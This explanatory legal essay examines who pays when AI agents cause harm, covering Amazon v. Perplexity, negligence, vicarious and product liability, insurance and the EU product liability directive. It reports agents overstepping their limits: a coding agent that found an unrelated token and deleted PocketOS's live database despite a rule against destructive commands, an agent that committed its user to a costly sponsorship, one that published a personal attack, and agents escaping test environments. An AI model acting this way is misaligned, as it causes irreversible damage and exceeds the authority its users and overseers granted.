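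Amazon has some reason to worry, because an attacker who hijacks an agent in a logged-in Amazon account could see addresses and order goods. If a shop can't tell agents from people, it can't apply extra checks to agents or warn customers when an agent starts to misbehave.

But the judges found Amazon's evidence weak, with little about actual security risks. Amazon also said the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, and the judges replied that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame it for that. This may be optimistic, since a customer who receives the wrong item will probably ask Amazon for a refund.

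Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the comparisons. Neither is very good, because Safari doesn't choose which products to buy, and a human shopper would be a second person whom Amazon could ban or sue.

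Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to hold back rival AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Masnick agrees that Amazon has a commercial motive, because it designs its store to tempt people into extra purchases, and this doesn't work on an agent sent to buy one item. He adds that browsers and privacy tools withhold identifying text every day. Wu notes that Amazon has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. The judges thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

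Whether an agent should identify itself is a separate question from whether a shop may turn it away. Honest labels would help with security even if shops had to admit every labeled agent. But as long as Amazon would use the label to block the Assistant, Perplexity had good reason to leave it off. Senator Warner's bill addresses both questions through its registration and fair-access rules, but not for browser agents. A developer that labels its browser agent honestly therefore risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

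### The same errand on another computer

The judges wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and their decision may not help agents built differently from Comet's. Each of OpenAI's dots, for instance, has a browser on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI's machines contact the shop directly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns developers that a court may treat such designs differently.

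| Who or what uses the customer's login | Whose computer contacts the website | Who has probably "accessed" it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, in an ordinary browser | The customer's | The customer |
| An agent in the customer's browser, such as Comet's Assistant | The customer's | The customer, according to the Ninth Circuit |
| An agent in a browser on the developer's computers, such as a dot | The developer's | Undecided, with more risk for the developer |
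| A friend, at home | The friend's | The friend |

A customer who asks the Assistant for socks is doing the same thing as one who asks a dot for them, and the shop has as much reason to object in one case as in the other. Wu thinks it makes no sense for a federal crime to depend on which machine runs the software, when nobody involved can see that at the time.

Wu would instead have courts ask whom the agent was acting for. They would presume that an agent doing what its user asked carries the user's permission, wherever it runs. The website could rebut this by showing that the developer had used the visit for its own purposes. If an agent sent to buy socks also copied thousands of prices for its developer's database, the developer would have entered on its own behalf and would need its own permission.

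This test also explains the case of the hijacked laptop, because the owner never sent it to the bank. The test is harder to apply when one visit serves two purposes, as when an agent chooses the seller that pays its developer a commission. The shop also never sees what the user asked for. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest from the developer during a lawsuit, but this would be slow and expensive for a shop smaller than Amazon.

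Copyright law offers some support for the view that who acts does not depend on where the machine is. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, compares the ruling with a case about the American cable company Cablevision. Its customers could record programmes on equipment at the company's premises, and a court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. An agent's user also starts the process, but the agent then makes choices that a video recorder does not, so its developer has a larger part in the result.

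The appeal judges decided only who would probably win, based on the evidence so far. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* reported that the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to reconsider the ruling, and the case went on in the district court. Amazon could still produce evidence there that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the judges believed. The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review the ruling is 9 December 2026. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents and the CFAA, and the others are free to disagree with it.

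### What the customer takes on

If the customer is the one who enters the website, she could be entering without permission. Normally she has permission, because Amazon gave her an account. But the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users.

*Van Buren* suggests that a customer doesn't violate anti-hacking law just by breaking a shop's rules about software, although the Supreme Court left the point open. She would be at greater legal risk if Amazon had closed her account and she had the agent log in with her husband's.

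Breach of contract is the more realistic threat. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, which had copied public LinkedIn profiles, on whether the copying broke the CFAA. But according to Ropes & Gray, the district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon is unlikely to want that much from an ordinary shopper, but it can close her account. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant. Amazon presumably loses less business by suing one start-up than by banning paying customers.

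### Lending a login to a friend or to an agent

Many people think that whoever lends a login should be responsible for how the borrower uses it. The Ninth Circuit partly agrees. It treated the Assistant as a tool and attributed the visit to the person who sent it, much as Willison assigns responsibility to someone who can be held accountable rather than to the agent.

The law treats a friend who logs in to your account differently from the Assistant. The friend is a person, so he has accessed the website himself and may need its permission as well as yours. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former recruitment executive whose associates had used a current employee's login, with that employee's consent, after the firm cancelled theirs. So a friend can be liable for accessing a website with your login even if you agreed to it. The Assistant's entry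 counts as yours alone, which is an advantage for most shoppers because their own permission covers the visit.

The ruling fits the moral view less well on Perplexity's decision to hide its agent. Perplexity knew that Amazon objected, and it could have chosen to identify the agent. Its customers may have known none of this. By the usual conditions for blame, Perplexity is much more to blame than they are, if hiding the agent was wrong at all. The judges could not divide responsibility that way under the CFAA, because Perplexity could be liable only if it had accessed Amazon's computers.

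A customer's contract with the website comes closer to making the person who lends a login responsible for everything done with it. Amazon's conditions of use have long required customers to accept responsibility for all activity under their account. Customers can be responsible for that activity without being to blame for it. For example, a customer may have to accept the consequences of an order that her agent placed by mistake, just as she might if her teenage son had placed it.

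The tool reasoning also doesn't work for every break-in by an agent. When Alice's agent hacked the cloud service, it entered a computer that she had no permission to enter in that way. If the agent was simply her tool, she entered the computer herself, even though she was asleep and had told the agent to check with her first. The CFAA requires intentional access, which probably protects her from a hacking charge.

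Deciding who entered the website also doesn't settle who is liable for what happens there. If the Assistant orders the wrong goods or exposes someone's address, the damage comes from what it did after entering. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

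## When does the person or business running an agent pay for the damage?

When an agent does damage, a victim who has a contract with the person or business running it can sue under that contract. Anyone else will usually have to prove negligence, meaning that a person or company did something careless, such as giving the agent too much access or ignoring its earlier mistakes. However badly the agent behaved, a negligence claim fails if everyone behind it took reasonable care.

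### What the victim has to prove

Suppose a company that manages rented flats uses an agent to sort tenants' messages. A tenant writes that her kitchen smells a bit like eggs. The agent books a plumber for the following week, and two days later a gas explosion injures her.

The company owes her a duty to take care for her safety. Whether it breached that duty depends mostly on what it did before her message arrived. A careful company would have tested how the agent handled reports of danger and told it to pass anything doubtful to a human. The company would struggle to defend itself if it did neither, but it might well win if it did both and the agent had dealt correctly with hundreds of similar messages.

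The tenant must also show that the carelessness caused her injury. If a human reviewer would also have booked the plumber for the following week, the lack of a reviewer didn't cause it. Deployers will often argue this when the missing precaution is a confirmation step, because people who approve nearly everything might have approved the harmful action too.

Foreseeability is easier for her to prove. It is enough that the company could have foreseen that an agent sorting messages might miss an emergency, even if it couldn't have foreseen that the word "eggs" would mislead the agent. A stranger's crime, such as an attack on the agent, can break the causal link between carelessness and harm, but it usually doesn't if a careful person would have guarded against that crime. A business that lets an agent read strangers' emails and send money can hardly claim now that a prompt injection was unforeseeable.

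Duty is the hardest element to prove when the loss is purely financial. American and English courts generally reject a stranger's negligence claim for lost money unless the loss follows from an injury or property damage. The café across the closed street usually can't sue for its lost trade, although the tenant can sue for her burns. Exceptions include careless information given to someone entitled to rely on it, which is how Moffatt won against Air Canada. Much of the harm agents do is to money and data, so courts could reject many claims under this rule before considering whether anyone was careless. The customers whose documents Alice's agent exposed would face this obstacle if they sued her for the money that identity thieves took.

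### What a confirmation step is worth

Lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, ran into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The employee in charge of the barge had been ashore since the previous afternoon. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. The owner had to bear part of the loss.

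Few precautions work every time, so it is more accurate to compare B with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a company keeps appointment records for dental clinics and runs an agent to tidy its files. The agent makes 5,000 deletions a year and has a 2% chance each year of wiping live records. That would cost the clinics $200,000, so the expected loss is $4,000 a year.

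The company could make an employee confirm every deletion. At a minute each and $30 an hour, this costs $2,500 a year. Suppose the employee sometimes clicks "yes" without reading, so the check catches three-quarters of the disasters. It then prevents $3,000 of expected loss for $2,500, so a company that leaves it out is careless.

But only 200 of the deletions touch live records. Confirming those costs $100 a year and prevents the same $3,000. Confirming the other 4,800 would cost $2,400 more and prevent almost nothing, so the company doesn't have to. Confirming them all might even do harm, because an employee who sees 200 requests a year will probably read them more carefully than one who sees 5,000.

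Very few deployers know the probability that their agent will cause harm (P), and courts rarely do the calculation. The formula is still useful for seeing which decisions matter. Every permission a business adds to an agent can increase the size of the loss (L), even if the agent is no more likely to make a mistake. Keeping a backup or making deletions reversible can reduce L without making the agent more reliable.

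The clinics' losses count in the calculation as much as the company's own. A company that considers only its own losses from a failure will take too few precautions, and liability is supposed to correct that.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne says reasonable care may not eliminate the risk agents pose to outsiders, and questions whether negligence would then be an adequate framework. In the example, an expected loss of $1,000 a year remains even when the company is careful, and under negligence alone the clinics bear it.

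### When software replaces an employee

The law treats much of this remaining risk differently when an employee makes the mistake. If a human clerk at the property company had carelessly misfiled the tenant's message, the company would have to pay, even if it had chosen, trained and supervised her well. The tenant would need to prove only that the clerk was careless in the course of her work.

Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by another legal person. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a tenant harmed by one has to prove that the company itself was careless. A company could therefore replace its clerk with software that makes exactly the same mistakes and owe less to the people it injures. That seems hard to justify, since the tenant suffers the same harm either way.

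In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention might let the people who use them escape liability. They propose judging programs by objective standards, as the law already judges people in many situations. A court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of his actions, or it can compare his conduct with reasonable care. The people who design, deploy and use the program would pay. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

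The proposal is attractive, but a court could apply the objective standard to either the agent's conduct or the company's precautions. If the court compares the agent's handling of the tenant's message with what a careful clerk would have done, the property company pays whenever its agent does worse, which is close to vicarious liability. If the court instead considers whether the company did enough to reduce the risk, the claim is one of ordinary negligence and the tenant may lose. In their examples, on defamation and copyright, Ayres and Balkin lean towards requiring companies to take reasonable steps to reduce risk.

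The choice matters most for an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people but different ones. Suppose the property company's agent misses half as many emergencies as its clerks did, but the one it missed was obvious to any human. The company improved its tenants' safety over the year, but its agent was careless if judged by that message alone. An employer can't defend a clerk's careless slip by pointing to her excellent record, so treating agents and employees alike would mean judging each message separately. A company would also pay for mistakes even after switching to something safer, though it should have fewer of them to pay for.

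### Plans that come apart

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to keep more of the old rules by looking at where an agent departed from its user's plan. The paper draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity. Two people carrying a piano upstairs share an activity because each intends that they carry it together, fits his plan around the other's, and adjusts as the other moves. They also stick with the job, and each knows all this about the other. Yao doesn't think AI agents really share plans this way, but they behave enough like partners that users rely on them as if they did. Harm often follows when the agents stop behaving like partners.

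One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 report in The New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

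Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the method. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job. On this view, whoever built or set up the agent without a spending limit or a confirmation step should be responsible for the sponsorship. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend.

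Yao has another rule for an agent that abandons its task. Courts distinguish an employee's detour from a "frolic". A delivery driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, and his employer still pays if he hits someone on the way. If he takes the van to the seaside for the day, he is on a frolic and the employer usually doesn't pay. For Yao, an agent is on a frolic when it starts pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

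To tell these cases apart, a court would examine the agent's log of instructions, messages and actions. It would check whether the harmful step served the user's goal, whether it was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent acted without required confirmation. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and kept poor records.

One weakness in the comparison with contractors is that an agent can't be sued. A builder's client can safely leave the method to the builder because the builder can be sued if he drops a beam on a neighbour. A neighbour injured by an agent would have to pursue a developer who knew nothing about the job. The rule also seems to favour the least attentive users, since someone who gives a vague order and leaves the agent unsupervised controls less of the method than someone who watches. Yao's allowance for users who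 knowingly grant wide autonomy helps with this, as would an old exception to the contractor rule that makes clients liable for choosing a contractor carelessly. That exception is easy to apply to software because the fault is the client's own.

Another of Yao's cases shows how the allowance might work. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, gave it little further instruction, and didn't read the post before it appeared. The operator never asked for an attack, but did choose to let a program publish statements about real people without review. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

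### California's ban on one defence

In California, AB 316 bars defendants from answering any of these theories of liability by blaming the software. The statute covers the company that trained a model, a firm that adapted it and a landlord who uses the adapted model.

Even with the statute, a claimant has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and defendants keep the other arguments that Baker McKenzie lists. In the gas case, the property company couldn't argue that the agent had decided by itself to book the plumber for the following week. It could still argue that a faulty cooker would have exploded that day anyway, or that the tenant had ignored a notice telling her to ring the gas emergency line.

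It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake from an agent with such a good record. That comes very close to the banned defence. A lawyer can't say "the AI did it on its own" but can still say "nothing in our tests suggested the AI would do this", and jurors may hear much the same thing. The statute only rules out the argument that a machine's independence is an excuse in itself.

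AB 316 probably matters most when a jury divides up the fault. A defendant may argue that other people and organisations contributed to the harm, but presumably can't ask the jury to assign, say, 40% of the fault to the agent. If the jury did that, the victim would never collect that 40%.

### The man with the hammer

The US Federal Trade Commission has taken a similar position without a new statute. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, someone asked its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Ferguson said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own, and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. The fullest published quotations are in Bolt (2026), *The FTC Chairman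 Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*.

Ferguson also claimed that in many cases where companies said an agent had escaped their control, the audit trails showed that someone had instructed it to do what it did. That may be true of some cases, but telling an agent to pursue a goal isn't telling it to use every possible means, and an agent, unlike a hammer, can choose what to act on. As in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, calling the agent a tool doesn't settle whose tool it was.

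Ferguson's earlier record suggests he wouldn't always hold the developer liable. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a company because other people might misuse a general-purpose product. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, after he became chairman. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, takes Ferguson's view to be that liability depends on who directed the tool, what they knew and what they controlled.

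The Associated Press reported in *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). He concludes that a business running agents will need records of who authorised each task and within what limits. Even a successful FTC case might not compensate the victims, and the FTC Act doesn't let them sue for themselves.

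### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting firm.

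PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used the token to send Railway one command, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live data and the backups stored with it.

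The next morning, a Saturday, people turned up to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his business customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected and hadn't checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless asked. Crane calls this reply a confession. Because the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, it is better evidence of what the agent's instructions were than of why the agent ignored them. But it makes the incident hard to fit into Ferguson's account, because PocketOS had told the agent not to run such commands.

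Railway had recovered the data by the time it replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands. Tom's Hardware read the post as an apparent admission that Railway was partly to blame.

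Crane says every Railway token gave almost unlimited power and that nothing warned him of this. Railway says it offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or project, but that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. It concedes that the choice wasn't obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more power than the job needed. A court would want to see the screen PocketOS used to create the token.

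| Who | What it could have done | What it could say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Kept a recent backup with another firm, and kept powerful tokens out of files the agent could read | It didn't know what the token could do |
| Anysphere, the maker of Cursor | Made the tool stop and ask before deleting remote data | It couldn't know how much power a customer's token had |
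| Anthropic, the model developer | Trained the model to ask for help when a credential fails | It controlled neither the token nor the backups |
| Railway, the hosting firm | Applied its 48-hour delay to commands from software | The command carried a valid token |

By Hand's test, the case against Railway looks strongest. It already had the delay on its website and extended it to software within days, so the burden can't have been very great, and the precaution would protect all its customers from human mistakes as well. (In an American court, a claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, but can use it to show that the precaution was feasible if the defendant denies this.)

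PocketOS is partly to blame, though. It held records that other businesses depended on, and its most recent usable backup was three months old. Crane himself says Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although he thinks the firm buried the warning. Even without AI, a separate daily copy would have been an inexpensive way to protect the records against fire, theft or an angry employee.

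According to Crane, Anysphere had advertised guardrails in Cursor that could stop an agent from destroying live systems. If so, PocketOS could argue that it reasonably relied on them. Anthropic was the furthest removed from the incident, but it is the only one of the four that could change how the model reacts to a failed login wherever people use it. Product liability law governs whether a claimant could call the model or the tool defective.

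Yao's questions wouldn't clear PocketOS of liability either. The deletion served the assigned task, however badly, so it wasn't a frolic. The agent used an unauthorised method and took an obviously dangerous step without confirmation, which points towards whoever should have required confirmation. Here, that could be Anysphere, Railway or PocketOS itself. If a rental business sued all four companies in California, AB 316 would stop them from blaming the agent, but they could still blame one another.

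The rental businesses would probably claim against PocketOS first, because they had a contract with it. Their claims against the other companies would be for lost trade and wasted time, and the rule on purely financial loss would be an obstacle. PocketOS, a small company that was perhaps less at fault than its suppliers, could therefore be the first to pay.

### Moving the loss by contract

PocketOS could then try to recover the money from its suppliers, but business contracts often limit or prevent this. Suppose the dental-records company pays its hosting firm $500 a month under a contract that caps the firm's liability at a year's fees. The hosting firm loses the records, and the clinics recover $200,000 from the company. Even if the hosting firm was entirely to blame, the company can recover only $6,000 from it and must pay the other $194,000 itself. Many contracts also exclude liability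 for lost data and lost profits, and under one of those the company might recover nothing.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover what someone else has to pay, moves the loss the other way. A hospital, for example, might refuse to use a start-up's agent unless the start-up promises to pay any claims by patients. But the start-up may not have enough money to keep that promise. If claims reach $20 million and the start-up has $1 million, the hospital still has to pay the other $19 million.

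These agreements don't reduce what the victim can claim. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which says they "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may scrutinize a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled in practice. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, and many American courts won't enforce one that covers gross negligence.

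In principle, contracts could assign each loss to the company that can prevent it at the lowest cost. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a firm the size of PocketOS usually has to accept the standard ones. The loss therefore tends to stay with the party that had the least bargaining power, whether or not it could have done much to reduce the risk.

### What insurance covers

A business's ordinary liability policy may not cover the damage an agent causes. In the United States, the standard general liability policy covers injuries and damage to physical property, which it defines to exclude electronic data. It might cover the gas explosion but probably not a deleted database. To cover the database, a business would need a cyber policy or professional liability insurance, which pays for mistakes in the services the business provides.

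Some insurers are also excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard exclusions for generative AI drafted by Verisk, a company that writes policy wording for much of the American industry. The exclusions are optional, so two businesses with policies that look similar may have different cover. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A property company with such a policy might lose cover for a clerk's work if it gave that work to an AI agent.

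Other insurers are selling the coverage these policies leave out. Yao notes that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that keep full logs and ask before taking risky steps. That would give deployers a reason to pay for those safeguards every year, not only after a lawsuit. But insurers have little history on which to base prices, and a business fully insured at a flat rate has less reason to be careful.

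### When the user has no money

A negligence claim compensates the victim only if the careless person has money or insurance. An individual who runs an agent from a laptop may have no savings, and home insurance policies often exclude business activities. A victim may win a $500,000 judgment against such a person and collect almost nothing. In the United States, the user can often clear a debt for ordinary negligence through bankruptcy. A user with only $5,000 to lose also has little financial reason to guard against a $500,000 loss. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant saw the same problem in making an agent its own legal person.

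Much then depends on whether another defendant was also at fault. Suppose the tenant in the gas case has medical bills of $500,000 and a jury adds $200,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 90% of the fault to the property company, which is bankrupt, and 10% to the developer. In California, each wrongdoer is liable for all of the victim's economic loss but only for its own share of the rest, so the developer would owe $520,000. In a state that limits every defendant to its own share, it would owe $70,000.

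California's rule protects the victim, but it can make a company that was slightly at fault pay nearly the whole bill. It also gives developers a reason to care who uses their agents, and for what. The rule has no effect if the developer wasn't at fault.

Legislators could require insurance instead, as they do for drivers. Yao accepts that when the responsible party has no money, compulsory insurance, strict liability or a compensation fund would serve victims better than carefully working out who was at fault. Requiring insurance seems reasonable for a business that lets agents handle other people's medical records or money, but it would be excessive for everyone who asks an agent to buy eggs. Anyone can also start an agent without registering it, so the people most likely to do serious damage and disappear may be the least likely to have insurance.

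## When does the company that built the agent pay?

The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion might prefer to sue Anysphere or Anthropic, which have far more money than PocketOS. To prove carelessness, they would have to find out how each company had trained and tested its software. Victims can also sue a maker under product liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness. They don't need to have bought the product.

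### What makes an agent defective

American courts recognise manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as a crack in one bottle out of a thousand. Software seldom has one, because every copy is identical. A design defect affects every item made to the same plan, and in many states the claimant must show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer plan. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that users wouldn't notice.

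Suppose an agent that tidies up computer files deletes some permanently, without asking, when it could have moved them to a folder for 30 days. The folder is an obvious alternative design and costs almost nothing. A general warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't help the developer much, because it doesn't tell users that deleted files can't be recovered. Courts also usually expect a maker to remove a danger when that is easy, not just warn about it.

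A defect in the design of the model itself is much harder to prove. The claimant would have to identify different training that would have prevented the harmful act without making the model much less useful, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's records. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a system that keeps learning after its release has no fixed design to judge. For design defects, strict product liability is often less strict than its name suggests, because the claim depends, as in negligence, on whether the company left out a reasonable precaution.

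### Is software a product?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, another summary of American case law, defines a product as tangible personal property, or anything else that people distribute and use in much the same way. Software fits this definition awkwardly, and courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In a 1991 case, two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because the book's contents were ideas. But the court suggested in passing that software might be a product when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

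The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, complains that AI developers use this uncertainty to argue that state product liability laws don't apply to them. Character Technologies made that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) says he had formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot on the company's platform, Character.AI. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that its output was protected speech.

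In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters wrote from those about the app's design. The design complaints were that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on a Florida court's ruling that Lyft's app was a product in a case where a pedestrian claimed it had distracted a driver. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the model's output as speech. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product.

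Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow her. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. It suggested that those lawsuits might give claimants false hope, or might overwhelm and destroy the AI industry.

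Conway's distinction should help the victims of agents more than the victims of chatbots. A chatbot does harm mostly through what it writes, so its developer can often argue that the complaint is about ideas. An agent that deletes a folder or sends money has expressed nothing. It is less like the mushroom encyclopedia than like a machine that picks and cooks the mushrooms. A developer could still argue that it sells a service rather than a product, because its agent runs on its own computers and customers pay by the month. American courts haven't settled that point.

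### Europe's answer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. The 1985 rules it replaces didn't mention software. The preamble, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies this definition to software that people reach over the internet and lists AI systems among its examples of software. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If one company builds an agent on another's model and the model makes the agent defective, both companies are liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the maker is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.

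The new rules apply to products that companies first put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, so neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union's official correction, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), closed this gap in May. A more serious problem is that the old rules still govern the many agents already on sale, though a court might treat an agent as a new product after a big enough change, such as replacing its model.

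Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| What the agent did | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Injured someone, or caused a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Deleted someone's family photographs | Yes |
| Ruined a laptop used for both home and work | Yes |
| Deleted a file used for both home and work | No |
| Wiped a company's database | No |
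| Ordered 400 ink cartridges instead of 4 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Exposed private documents | No, though data protection law may help |

The directive treats the laptop and the file differently because lawmakers feared too many lawsuits and excluded data with any professional use. The table also shows that the directive does little for the victims in most of the cases discussed so far. PocketOS, its customers and the woman with the cartridges would all have to rely on contract or negligence.

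### The wiped photographs

Suppose that in January 2027 a father in Munich subscribes to a newly launched agent and asks it to delete duplicate photographs from his laptop. The agent also deletes the originals and empties the bin. A data recovery firm charges him €900 and gets most of the originals back.

He has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. He may not need to explain what went wrong inside the agent, because a court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. Deleting originals when asked to delete duplicates seems to be such a malfunction.

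The developer might reply that he had asked for something else, such as removing everything from before 2020. Its logs would then matter as evidence of what he asked for. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical material in a form he can understand. If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

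If the evidence is too technical for the claimant to prove his case even after disclosure, the court must presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the loss, once he shows that this is probable. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, so the claimant may still lose. The presumptions mainly shift the burden of explaining a complicated system to the company that built it.

Several of the developer's usual defences would fail. A contract term limiting its liability to $100 would have no effect against the claimant. Makers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but a developer can't do this if the defect came from an update it supplied or from its failure to supply one needed for safety. An attacker hijacking the agent with hidden text wouldn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the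 loss. The claimant would still have to show that an agent open to such an attack was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and he could point to any cybersecurity requirements the agent failed to meet.

The developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this company knew, so it isn't enough that the model did something its developer didn't predict, as models often do. Running the agent on a thousand folders of duplicates would probably have revealed the problem. The developer also has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the product through updates. Member states may abolish this defence for some kinds of product.

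He might recover less, or nothing, if he had been careless, for example by approving the agent's clear list of the files without looking at it. Even if he was careful, he might not recover much. The directive covers his €900 bill but leaves compensation for distress to national law, and under German law people rarely receive money for the sentimental value of lost things. If he had a free backup, he would have no material loss. Few people would hire a lawyer over €900, so the rules may matter more when a consumer association sues on behalf of thousands of people.

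### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that a government bill to replace the German product liability act of 1989 had its first reading in parliament on 4 March, and that the new act was due to take effect on 9 December. If a country is late, its consumers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Its courts must still interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they can. That might extend "product" to software, but it could hardly create a new duty to disclose evidence.

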